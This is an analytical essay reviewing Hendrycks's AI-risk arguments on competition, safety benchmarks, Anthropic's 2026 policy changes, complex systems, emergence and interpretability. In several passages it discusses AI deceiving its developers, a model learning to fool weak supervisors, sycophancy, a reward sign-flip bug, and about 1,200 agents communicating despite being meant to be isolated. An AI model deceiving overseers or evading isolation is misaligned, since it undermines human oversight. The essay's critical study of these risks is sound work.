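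They do not think domestication guarantees that AI will be safe. An army could breed AI to kill, much as people have bred fighting dogs. They also agree with Hendrycks that AIs would be very dangerous if they "went feral", copying themselves and competing for resources without human supervision. In Quillette (2026), Boudry still finds it strange that people worried about AI pay so little attention to evolution, since evolution is a proven way of producing selfish and aggressive creatures.

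A clever AI might hide its selfishness from its breeders. Boudry and Friederich reply that this assumes the selfishness that natural selection was supposed to explain. They are right, but they acknowledge that a deceptive AI would be just as dangerous if training produced it in some other way.

The survey suggests a better reply, that the breeders face selection too. A company that rejects a profitable but deceptive system may lose to one that accepts it. Boudry and Friederich answer that even a ruthless market need not favor dangerous traits, and they compare AI with aviation and nuclear energy. Aviation is a good example for them because airlines do not want planes that crash, and they can see the defect and suffer from it. That check would be much weaker for an AI system that served its buyer well while harming other people, or that hid its faults. The disagreement is therefore mostly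 about whether developers can detect bad traits and whether they are harmed by ignoring them, which evolutionary theory cannot settle.

### Accidents without a rival

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that ending the races would not be enough, because accidents happen even without competition. Their main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The space race with the Soviet Union had largely ended by then. They also cite Chernobyl and a 1979 leak of anthrax from a Soviet military facility in Sverdlovsk, which killed at least 66 people.

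Challenger is a poor example of an accident without outside pressure. The Rogers Commission, which investigated it for the president, devoted a chapter of its report to the pressures on the shuttle program and found that the country's reliance on the shuttle had put "relentless pressure" on NASA to fly more often. NASA was aiming for 24 flights a year by 1990 and had managed nine in 1985. It was also competing with Europe's Ariane rocket for commercial satellites. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, warned that cold weather might stop the rubber seals from working. The commission concluded that their managers overruled them to accommodate a major customer. A few pages after its claim about competition, the survey mentions that keeping up the pace of launches had taken priority over safety.

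The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave a subtler explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). On her account, engineers had found damaged seals after earlier flights and judged each case acceptable under NASA's rules, so damage gradually came to seem normal. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance". In her view, managers did not knowingly risk the crew's lives. Schedule pressure was so much a part of the culture that nobody had to order anyone to take a risk.

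That saves part of the survey's claim, since deadlines, budgets and customers can create pressure without a direct rival. It also makes races harder to separate from organizational failures. The anthrax in Sverdlovsk, for example, was part of a weapons program that grew out of an arms race.

The survey's example from AI is a small accident at OpenAI. Researchers were using human ratings to train a language model to write pleasant text, but a mistake during a code cleanup flipped the sign of the reward, so the model learned to write what people rated worst. Daniel Ziegler and his co-authors explained in 2019 that this mistake would normally produce gibberish, but the output stayed fluent because the bug also flipped the sign of a second term, which limited how far the model's language could drift from ordinary text. The researchers had told raters to give very low scores to sexually explicit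 text, so the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished.

No one was hurt. The incident happened only because several ordinary conditions coincided, including the time of day. Ziegler and his co-authors suggested letting any rater halt the training, just as any worker can stop a Toyota production line by pulling a cord.

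Hendrycks and colleagues also recommend broader remedies, including that developers hire outsiders to attack their systems, release models in stages, and present evidence that a new model will be safe before they start training it. They also want developers to appoint a chief risk officer and an audit team that reports to the board, and to have at least 30% of their research scientists work on safety. Most of these measures come from other industries, and the survey offers no evidence that they work in AI companies. They could fail, as they do in one of the survey's fictional stories, where a chief risk officer objects to two new models, loses the argument both times and resigns.

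### What counts as a safety improvement

The 30% target is meaningful only if people can tell which research is safety research. In 2022, Hendrycks and Mazeika had proposed counting research that improves safety relative to a model's general capabilities. The survey gives the example of training a model to satisfy its users. The model produces less toxic language, but it also gets better at reasoning and writing code because users like clever answers. The extra ability could help an attacker or make the model harder to control, so overall risk may rise even though the model scores better on safety.

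In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart, Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues checked how often safety benchmarks simply measure capability. They gave 26 chat models a dozen tests of general ability, such as mathematics and medical questions. They combined the results into one capabilities score, weighted to capture as much of the variation between models as possible, which was about 71%. Then they ranked the models by this score and by each safety benchmark and calculated how closely the two rankings matched. A correlation of 100% means the same order, 0% means no relationship, and −100% means the reverse order.

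| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long texts (used in research on supervising advanced AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognizes everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups equally when making decisions | 33.2% |
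| Human Jailbreaks | Resists prompts designed to defeat its safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge that could help make biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the average correlation between the ability tests was 67.5%. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks largely tracked general capability, which lets a company present a more powerful model as a safer one. More capable models knew more about ethics but were more sycophantic. Ren and colleagues also compared how well models judged their own confidence using the Brier score, which ForecastBench uses to grade forecasts. The score had a 95.5% correlation with plain accuracy.

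The sample was only 26 models, and models from the same family are not fully independent. With a sample that small, a measured correlation of 33% is compatible with a true value anywhere from slightly below zero to a little over 60%. Ren and colleagues treated any correlation under 40% as low, so they may have misclassified some benchmarks.

A property can also be important even if it correlates highly with capabilities. If more capable models make fewer dangerous mistakes, they are safer in that respect, whatever the reason. Ren and colleagues would answer that researchers should leave such problems to the companies, which will solve them by building better models, and work on the ones that remain or get worse. This is sensible advice about where to spend effort, provided the trend continues, but the study did not measure risk.

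In 2025 Ren and other researchers followed it with MASK, a benchmark designed to separate honesty from accuracy. It first establishes what a model treats as true, then pressures the model to say something else and checks whether it contradicts itself. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest, the kind of difference TruthfulQA had failed to capture.

### Anthropic and the race in 2026

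In their 2023 survey, Hendrycks and colleagues used Anthropic as an example of good intentions giving way to competition. Safety-minded employees had left OpenAI to start the company, which then decided it needed to sell products too. They wrote that such people's values "do not stand a chance" against evolutionary pressures.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the commitments to pause unilaterally from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling increasingly dangerous models. According to the Center for AI Safety newsletter *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security*, the argument for doing so is that a developer that stops alone falls behind while barely reducing the overall risk. The military leader faces the same problem in a race between countries. The newsletter describes a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up AI development, and faster development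 encourages companies to loosen their commitments further.

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute sees the change differently, saying that Anthropic's policy had always focused on future catastrophes and neglected the harm that current AI can do, and that the company was now dropping a "veneer of safety". If so, competition may have mostly revealed priorities that Anthropic already had.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all gradually reversed their bans on military uses between 2024 and 2026. Four companies with different owners are unlikely to have changed their minds independently. The common cause could be fear of rivals, but it could also be the appeal of a rich customer. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI, blamed rivalry. When he resigned in September, he said that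 both companies cared more about beating each other and foreign competitors than about safety (Fortune, 2026).

On 18 November, CAIS and a coalition of public figures released *The MisAnthropic Statement*, declaring that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Anthropic's shares started trading the next day, in an offering that raised more than $81 billion (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*). More than 1,000 people signed the statement within a week. They ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI built as fast as possible (Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*). CAIS accuses Anthropic of warning about AI that improves itself while advertising it to investors, of weakening its safety policy, and of lobbying to weaken safety bills.

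Singling out one company is a little odd under CAIS's own theory, because if competition drives these decisions, another company in Anthropic's position would probably have made them too. The statement's website acknowledges that Anthropic's rivals are also racing, but says that only Anthropic uses a reputation for safety to its advantage. This is a systemic argument of a sort, since companies have less reason to be safe if investors and employees reward a reputation for safety without checking whether it is deserved.

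Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out the company's case in an essay on 30 November, the sequel to his September call for a slowdown. He announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, reproduces a passage in which Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay. He calls six weeks very substantial when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But he rejects a general pause because it could let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, and because he thinks companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed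 they could.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, welcomes the essay but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to seek one, resuming slowly only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race.

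The delay is still evidence against the survey's claim that good values do not stand a chance, since Anthropic made a real sacrifice that no rival had agreed to share. But the company itself chose the length of the delay, nine months after it gave up the commitments that might have forced a longer one. Anthropic would find it harder to keep delaying if a competitor pulled ahead before the safety work was finished.

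## The 2024 textbook and the claim that AI is a complex system

The 2023 survey described specific ways in which competition, careless organizations and malicious people make one another more dangerous. Hendrycks's textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2024), gives a general reason to expect such interactions. In its fifth chapter, Hendrycks argues that neural networks, the companies that build them and the societies that use them are all complex systems, so they can't be made safe by fixing faulty parts one at a time, as one would repair a watch.

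### Neither a mechanism nor an average

People can understand a bicycle by tracing the causes in order, from the pedals to the chain to the wheels. Nobody can trace the causes this way in a box of gas with 10²³ particles, but physicists can work with averages over the particles, which give them temperature and pressure. Hendrycks calls both methods reductionist because both treat the whole as the sum of its parts.

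Neither method works on an ant colony. The ants affect one another in too many ways to trace. Averages also fail, because they work best when the parts behave more or less independently, and ants constantly respond to other ants. A hundred army ants on the ground will walk in circles until they die, while tens of thousands will swarm over prey and build bridges across gaps in their trail. No one could have predicted this by studying a single ant, however closely.

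The textbook therefore defines a complex system as one whose many connected parts together produce emergent features. These are features that none of the parts has and that nobody can in practice derive by studying the parts in isolation.

The words "in practice" matter because, as Hendrycks concedes, complexity can lie in people's understanding of a system and not in the system itself. Physicists needed decades to derive the behavior of gases from the behavior of molecules. Superconductivity, the ability of some very cold materials to conduct electricity without resistance, also looked complex until physicists realized that the electrons were forming pairs. Hendrycks's concession weakens the argument considerably. If neural networks are complex only because people don't yet understand them, the claim that nobody can explain them part by part describes the state of research in 2024, and later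 research could overturn it.

### Seven hallmarks

Scientists have no standard definition of complexity, so the chapter also lists seven features that complex systems tend to share and looks for each of them in neural networks.

| Hallmark | Meaning | Evidence from neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Emergence | The whole has features that no part has | Large language models can do three-digit arithmetic that small ones cannot, without special training |
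| Feedback and nonlinearity | Effects loop back on their causes, and small changes can have large effects | A little noise added to a picture of a cat can make a model confidently misidentify it |
| Self-organization | Order appears without a central plan | Training shapes the network, and nobody assigns jobs to its parts |
| Self-organized criticality | The system keeps itself near a tipping point | Some abilities appear abruptly during training |
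| Distributed functionality | Many parts share each task | One feature activates many neurons, and one neuron responds to many features |
| Scalable structure | Properties change with size according to a power law | Prediction errors fall steadily as models and datasets grow |
| Adaptive behavior | The system adjusts to new conditions | A language model can pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt |

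The evidence for self-organization and distributed functionality is good. Nonlinearity is a weak test of whether a system is complex, because many simple devices are nonlinear too. The evidence for criticality rests mostly on one study of "grokking", in which a small network learned to fill in blanks in tables of symbols. Its accuracy on unseen entries stayed near zero for about 100,000 training steps, then rose to almost 100% by step one million. One abrupt rise does not show that a system keeps returning to a tipping point, as a sandpile does when grains keep falling on it.

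The power law is odder evidence. The textbook takes it from a DeepMind study of a model called Chinchilla:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. N is the size of the model, D is the amount of training data, and E is the lowest loss any model could reach. The researchers estimated the other constants from experiments and put α at about 0.34, so doubling the model's size shrinks the middle term by about a fifth. The chapter has just argued that averages cannot capture complex systems, but loss is an average over a huge number of predictions, and this short equation describes it well.

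Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, build a research program on such regularities. They expect a theory that resembles physics and describes coarse statistics instead of individual neurons. Parts of it already help developers, who can choose the learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the network, on a small, cheap model and reuse it on a large one. But Simon and colleagues acknowledge that a model's goals and personality are furthest from their theory. Averages can therefore describe some properties of neural networks, but so far they offer little insight into the ones that worry safety researchers most.

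### Chaos in one line

The chapter illustrates feedback with an equation for the size of an animal population:

x(n+1) = r·x(n)·(1 − x(n))

Here x(n) is the population in generation n, as a fraction of the largest the environment can support, and r is the growth rate. A small population grows because food is plentiful, and a large one shrinks because it is overcrowded.

At r = 3.2 the population settles into alternating between about 0.51 and 0.80. Putting 0.513 into the equation gives 3.2 × 0.513 × 0.487, or about 0.80, and putting 0.80 back in gives 0.51 again. Two populations that start 0.001 apart end up in the same cycle.

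At r = 3.8, populations that start almost equal soon diverge. Suppose one starts at 0.400 and another at 0.401. After five generations they are still close, at 0.915 and 0.909. After twelve they are at 0.33 and 0.82, and after fifteen they are at 0.95 and 0.22, a gap nearly as wide as the population's whole range. Other starting points give similar results, usually within fifteen to twenty generations. Forecasting the population much further ahead would require impossibly precise measurements, even though the equation contains no randomness.

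The equation illustrates unpredictability and is not a model of AI. It has one variable rather than many interacting parts, so it also shows that a system can be unpredictable without being complex.

### Lessons for AI safety

The chapter draws five lessons. One is that nobody can find every danger by reasoning alone. Drug companies run clinical trials because no theory covers everything that happens in a human body, and AI developers need experiments for the same reason. Another is that a system can pursue a subgoal at the expense of the goal it was meant to serve. Hendrycks imagines a politician who wants to improve residents' lives, tries to do so by creating jobs, and ends up approving a plant that leaks toxic waste. An AI agent that breaks a long task into smaller ones could go wrong in the same way.

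Two lessons concern size. A system that is safe when small may become unsafe when developers scale it up. For instance, a model might not try to deceive anyone until it was able to succeed. Yet complex systems that work have usually grown out of simpler ones that worked, so developers should still start small and scale up cautiously. The remaining lesson is that any system that depends on human reliability is unreliable. Requiring a person to approve an AI's decisions is therefore a weak safeguard, especially when the AI acts faster than people can follow.

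The advice to experiment is hard to reconcile with the 2022 guide, which argued that humanity could not survive an existential failure and learn from it. Experimenting on small systems avoids this problem, but if new dangers appear with size, those experiments may miss the most important ones. Hendrycks accepts this and presents cautious scaling as the best available option, without promising that it will work. The chapter does not explain how a developer could work out how large a step is safe.

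### Wicked problems

Hendrycks separates puzzles, problems and wicked problems. *Complex Systems for AI Safety*, a page of review questions on the textbook's website, gives an example of each. Drawing up a school timetable is a puzzle, because all the necessary information is available from the start. A refrigerator that does not get cold enough is a problem, because somebody has to investigate, but it will be obvious when the repair has worked. Plastic pollution is a wicked problem, because it has many causes and its remedies are only better or worse than each other and can have side effects. When one university campus banned single-use water bottles, people forgot their reusable ones and bought more sugary drinks.

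The textbook classes AI safety with plastic pollution as a problem that people may never be able to call solved. It also warns that sensible interventions can backfire. In 2012, for example, Northern Ireland began paying businesses to heat their buildings with renewable fuels such as wood pellets. The subsidy was slightly higher than the price of the pellets, so businesses made money by burning more than they needed, and some reportedly heated empty buildings.

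Hendrycks compares a system like this to a ball in a valley, which rolls back whenever somebody kicks it uphill. The better approach is to reshape the valley. In 1989, Mexico City banned cars on certain days according to their license plates, and people responded by buying extra cars, often old and polluting ones. The Netherlands built good cycling routes instead, and people there now make about 27% of their trips by bike. For AI, the equivalent would be to reduce competitive pressure and change the culture of research so that developers had less reason to cut corners.

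This is good advice, but not all the examples support it. The mistake in Northern Ireland was simple: officials left out a rule from the similar scheme in Great Britain that lowered the rate paid after a certain number of hours. They needed to compare two prices, which hardly requires a theory of complex systems. The chapter's list of successes also includes the eradication of smallpox and the treaty that phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Each campaign targeted a single hazard. Their methods were systemic because they needed cooperation between many countries, but someone working through a list of separate dangers could have chosen the same targets.

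### Whether new abilities really appear suddenly

The claim that large models suddenly gain abilities supports both the first hallmark and the warning about scale. It comes from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), which defined an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. People could not have predicted such an ability by extrapolating from smaller models.

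In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the models. Suppose an answer is ten symbols long and a model gets each symbol right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of getting the whole answer right is p¹⁰. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95, that chance goes from 0.1% to 11% to 60%. A test that gives credit only for perfect answers will show almost no progress and then a jump, even though the model has been improving steadily. When Schaeffer and colleagues switched to measures that gave partial credit, many of the jumps turned into smooth curves.

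*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested this explanation on multiple-choice exams. It plotted performance against the model's loss instead of its size, using accuracy and two smooth measures, the probability the model gave to the right answer and the Brier score. All three stayed flat until the loss fell below a certain level and then improved. The choice of measure therefore does not explain every jump.

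Researchers still disagree about how much it explains. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the suddenness as contested, and *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) rejects both the view that all emergence is a mirage and the view that none of it is. Loss is also an incomplete guide to what a model can do. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) cites evidence that two models can predict text equally well and still differ dramatically in ability on test data unlike their training data.

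*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sensibly proposes that researchers who think they have found a jump try a continuous score, separate easy questions from hard ones, vary the prompts, and look for changes inside the network that begin before the visible improvement. Grokking, the textbook's own example of a tipping point, does poorly on the last of these checks. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues analyzed a small network that had grokked a kind of addition, and found that the part responsible had been forming gradually, well before the network's accuracy on new examples rose sharply.

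*Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) points out that AI researchers use "emergence" for surprising jumps on a test or for abilities that nobody trained a model to have, and it tries to return the discussion to the word's meaning in complexity science. A whole can gradually develop a feature that none of its parts has, so Schaeffer's argument doesn't undermine the textbook's definition. It mainly casts doubt on the warning that danger may arrive without notice.

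Even there the threat is only partial. A ten-step cyberattack fails if the model completes only nine steps, so the harm can jump while the underlying skill improves gradually. But a developer who tracked the skill step by step would see the jump coming, which is a reason to measure more finely.

### Explaining networks part by part

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to identify what individual neurons, or circuits of connected neurons, do inside a network. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott use the textbook's reasoning to argue that the field should get fewer resources. They point out that meteorologists do not follow every molecule in the air and psychologists do not explain decisions neuron by neuron.

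Their best argument is that an advanced model is too large for a short explanation to capture. Its weights fill terabytes, while an explanation a person can hold in mind takes perhaps a paragraph. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, a vastly smaller model could probably do the same job. Any explanation short enough to be useful must therefore leave things out, and it will tend to leave out the unusual cases, where much of the danger lies.

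They also describe a decade of disappointing results. One popular method highlighted the parts of an image that seemed to affect a model's output most, but the highlighted parts barely changed when researchers replaced layers of the network with random numbers. DeepMind researchers spent months finding the neurons behind one task in Chinchilla, and those neurons did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders, which are meant to break a network's activity into a small number of meaningful features, did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful requests.

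The argument about size is convincing when the goal is to explain a whole model. It is less convincing for narrower questions, such as whether a model is lying in a particular conversation. Those may need only a partial explanation, just as a doctor can explain a fever without explaining the entire body.

Potts (2025), an interpretability researcher, responds to the skeptics in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* by arguing that neural networks ought to be easier to understand than living things, because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built. Biologists, Potts adds, have not given up on the harder task. But Potts concedes that interpretability had not yet produced a safety success. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic in 2025, people noticed the problem from its behavior, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the training and the instructions.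 As far as the public knows, circuit analysis did not help.

Some of the field's leaders have moved toward the skeptics. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* says the company's team has turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to work it can test on practical tasks. Nanda, who had explained grokking, leads that team. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) pointed to a case at Anthropic in which simply nudging a model's internal activity had worked better than more complex methods. The podcaster Robert Wiblin described the field's most ambitious vision as "probably dead" when introducing an interview with Nanda.

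*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys what the field has achieved. Researchers can now extract recognizable features from large models, trace some circuits and make targeted changes. In one case, they used a model's internal activity to detect a hidden deceptive behavior that standard output tests had missed. Yet many behaviors remain unexplained, the detailed methods require too many resources to use on the largest models, and the assumption that understanding a model makes it safer is "largely untested". Even explanations of tiny networks keep changing. In 2023, one team explained how a small network had learned a type of algebra. A second team argued in 2024 that the explanation was incomplete, and a third found gaps in both accounts in 2025.

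So Hendrycks and Hiscott were largely right about complete explanations, though their verdict that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent" is too harsh. Their preferred alternative, representation engineering, which Hendrycks helped to develop, also has problems. Researchers look for patterns across many neurons and then strengthen or weaken them. Barez and colleagues report that such adjustments often work less well on tasks that differ even slightly from those used to find the pattern, so this top-down approach does not avoid the problem of unusual cases either.

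### Whether the label predicts anything

Jacob Steinhardt, who supervised Hendrycks's doctoral research, made a similar case in a 2023 essay on why complex systems are hard to control. For example, new highways attract new drivers until traffic is as bad as before, and a predator brought into a park to eat a pest also eats the native animals. Steinhardt argued that deep learning systems will be similarly hard to control because their parts adapt and affect one another.

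One reader replied that this was close to circular. If people call a system complex partly because it is hard to understand, it is unsurprising that complex systems are hard to control. The reader also complained that most of the examples involved a single attempt at control. People usually learn something from a failure and try again.

Both complaints have some force. Steinhardt's examples include companies, markets, political parties, germs, the climate and the internet, and people have had very different degrees of success in predicting and controlling them. Central banks often do bring inflation down. The textbook notes that anyone can predict that a January day in the northern hemisphere will be colder than a day in June. Knowing that something is a complex system therefore does not show which of its properties people can predict or control.

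Steinhardt anticipated the objection that neural networks may be a poor match for the other examples, since neurons, unlike drivers or bacteria, are not agents with interests of their own. He answered that larger groups of neurons might come to act like agents, and that a deployed model also interacts with people and companies, which are agents. He acknowledged that the worst difficulties, such as resistance to change and unintended goals, were not yet common in neural networks.

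The essay is most useful where it gives specific advice. Steinhardt advises against training a model under weak supervision and gradually improving the supervisors, because the model could learn to fool the weak supervisors and then get better at deception as they improved. It would be safer to start with strict supervision, and researchers could test that by training models both ways. But the idea comes from an analogy with antibiotics, where a low dose lets resistant bacteria survive, and its value doesn't depend on calling a neural network a complex system.

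A recent incident is a harder test because it involved many AIs. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, found that in July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents had communicated with one another, although each was supposed to be isolated.

This is the kind of event that the textbook leads readers to expect. The communication took place between agents, so nobody could have observed it by testing one agent alone. But the textbook predicts only that surprising things will happen when many parts interact, and almost any surprise would fit that prediction. It did not say that agents would find ways to communicate, how many it would take, or what they would do next. A security engineer with an ordinary checklist would also have asked whether the isolation worked, and that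 question was more specific than anything in the theory. To get credit for a prediction, researchers would have to make it beforehand, for example by naming something that a thousand agents will do together but ten will not, and then running both groups.
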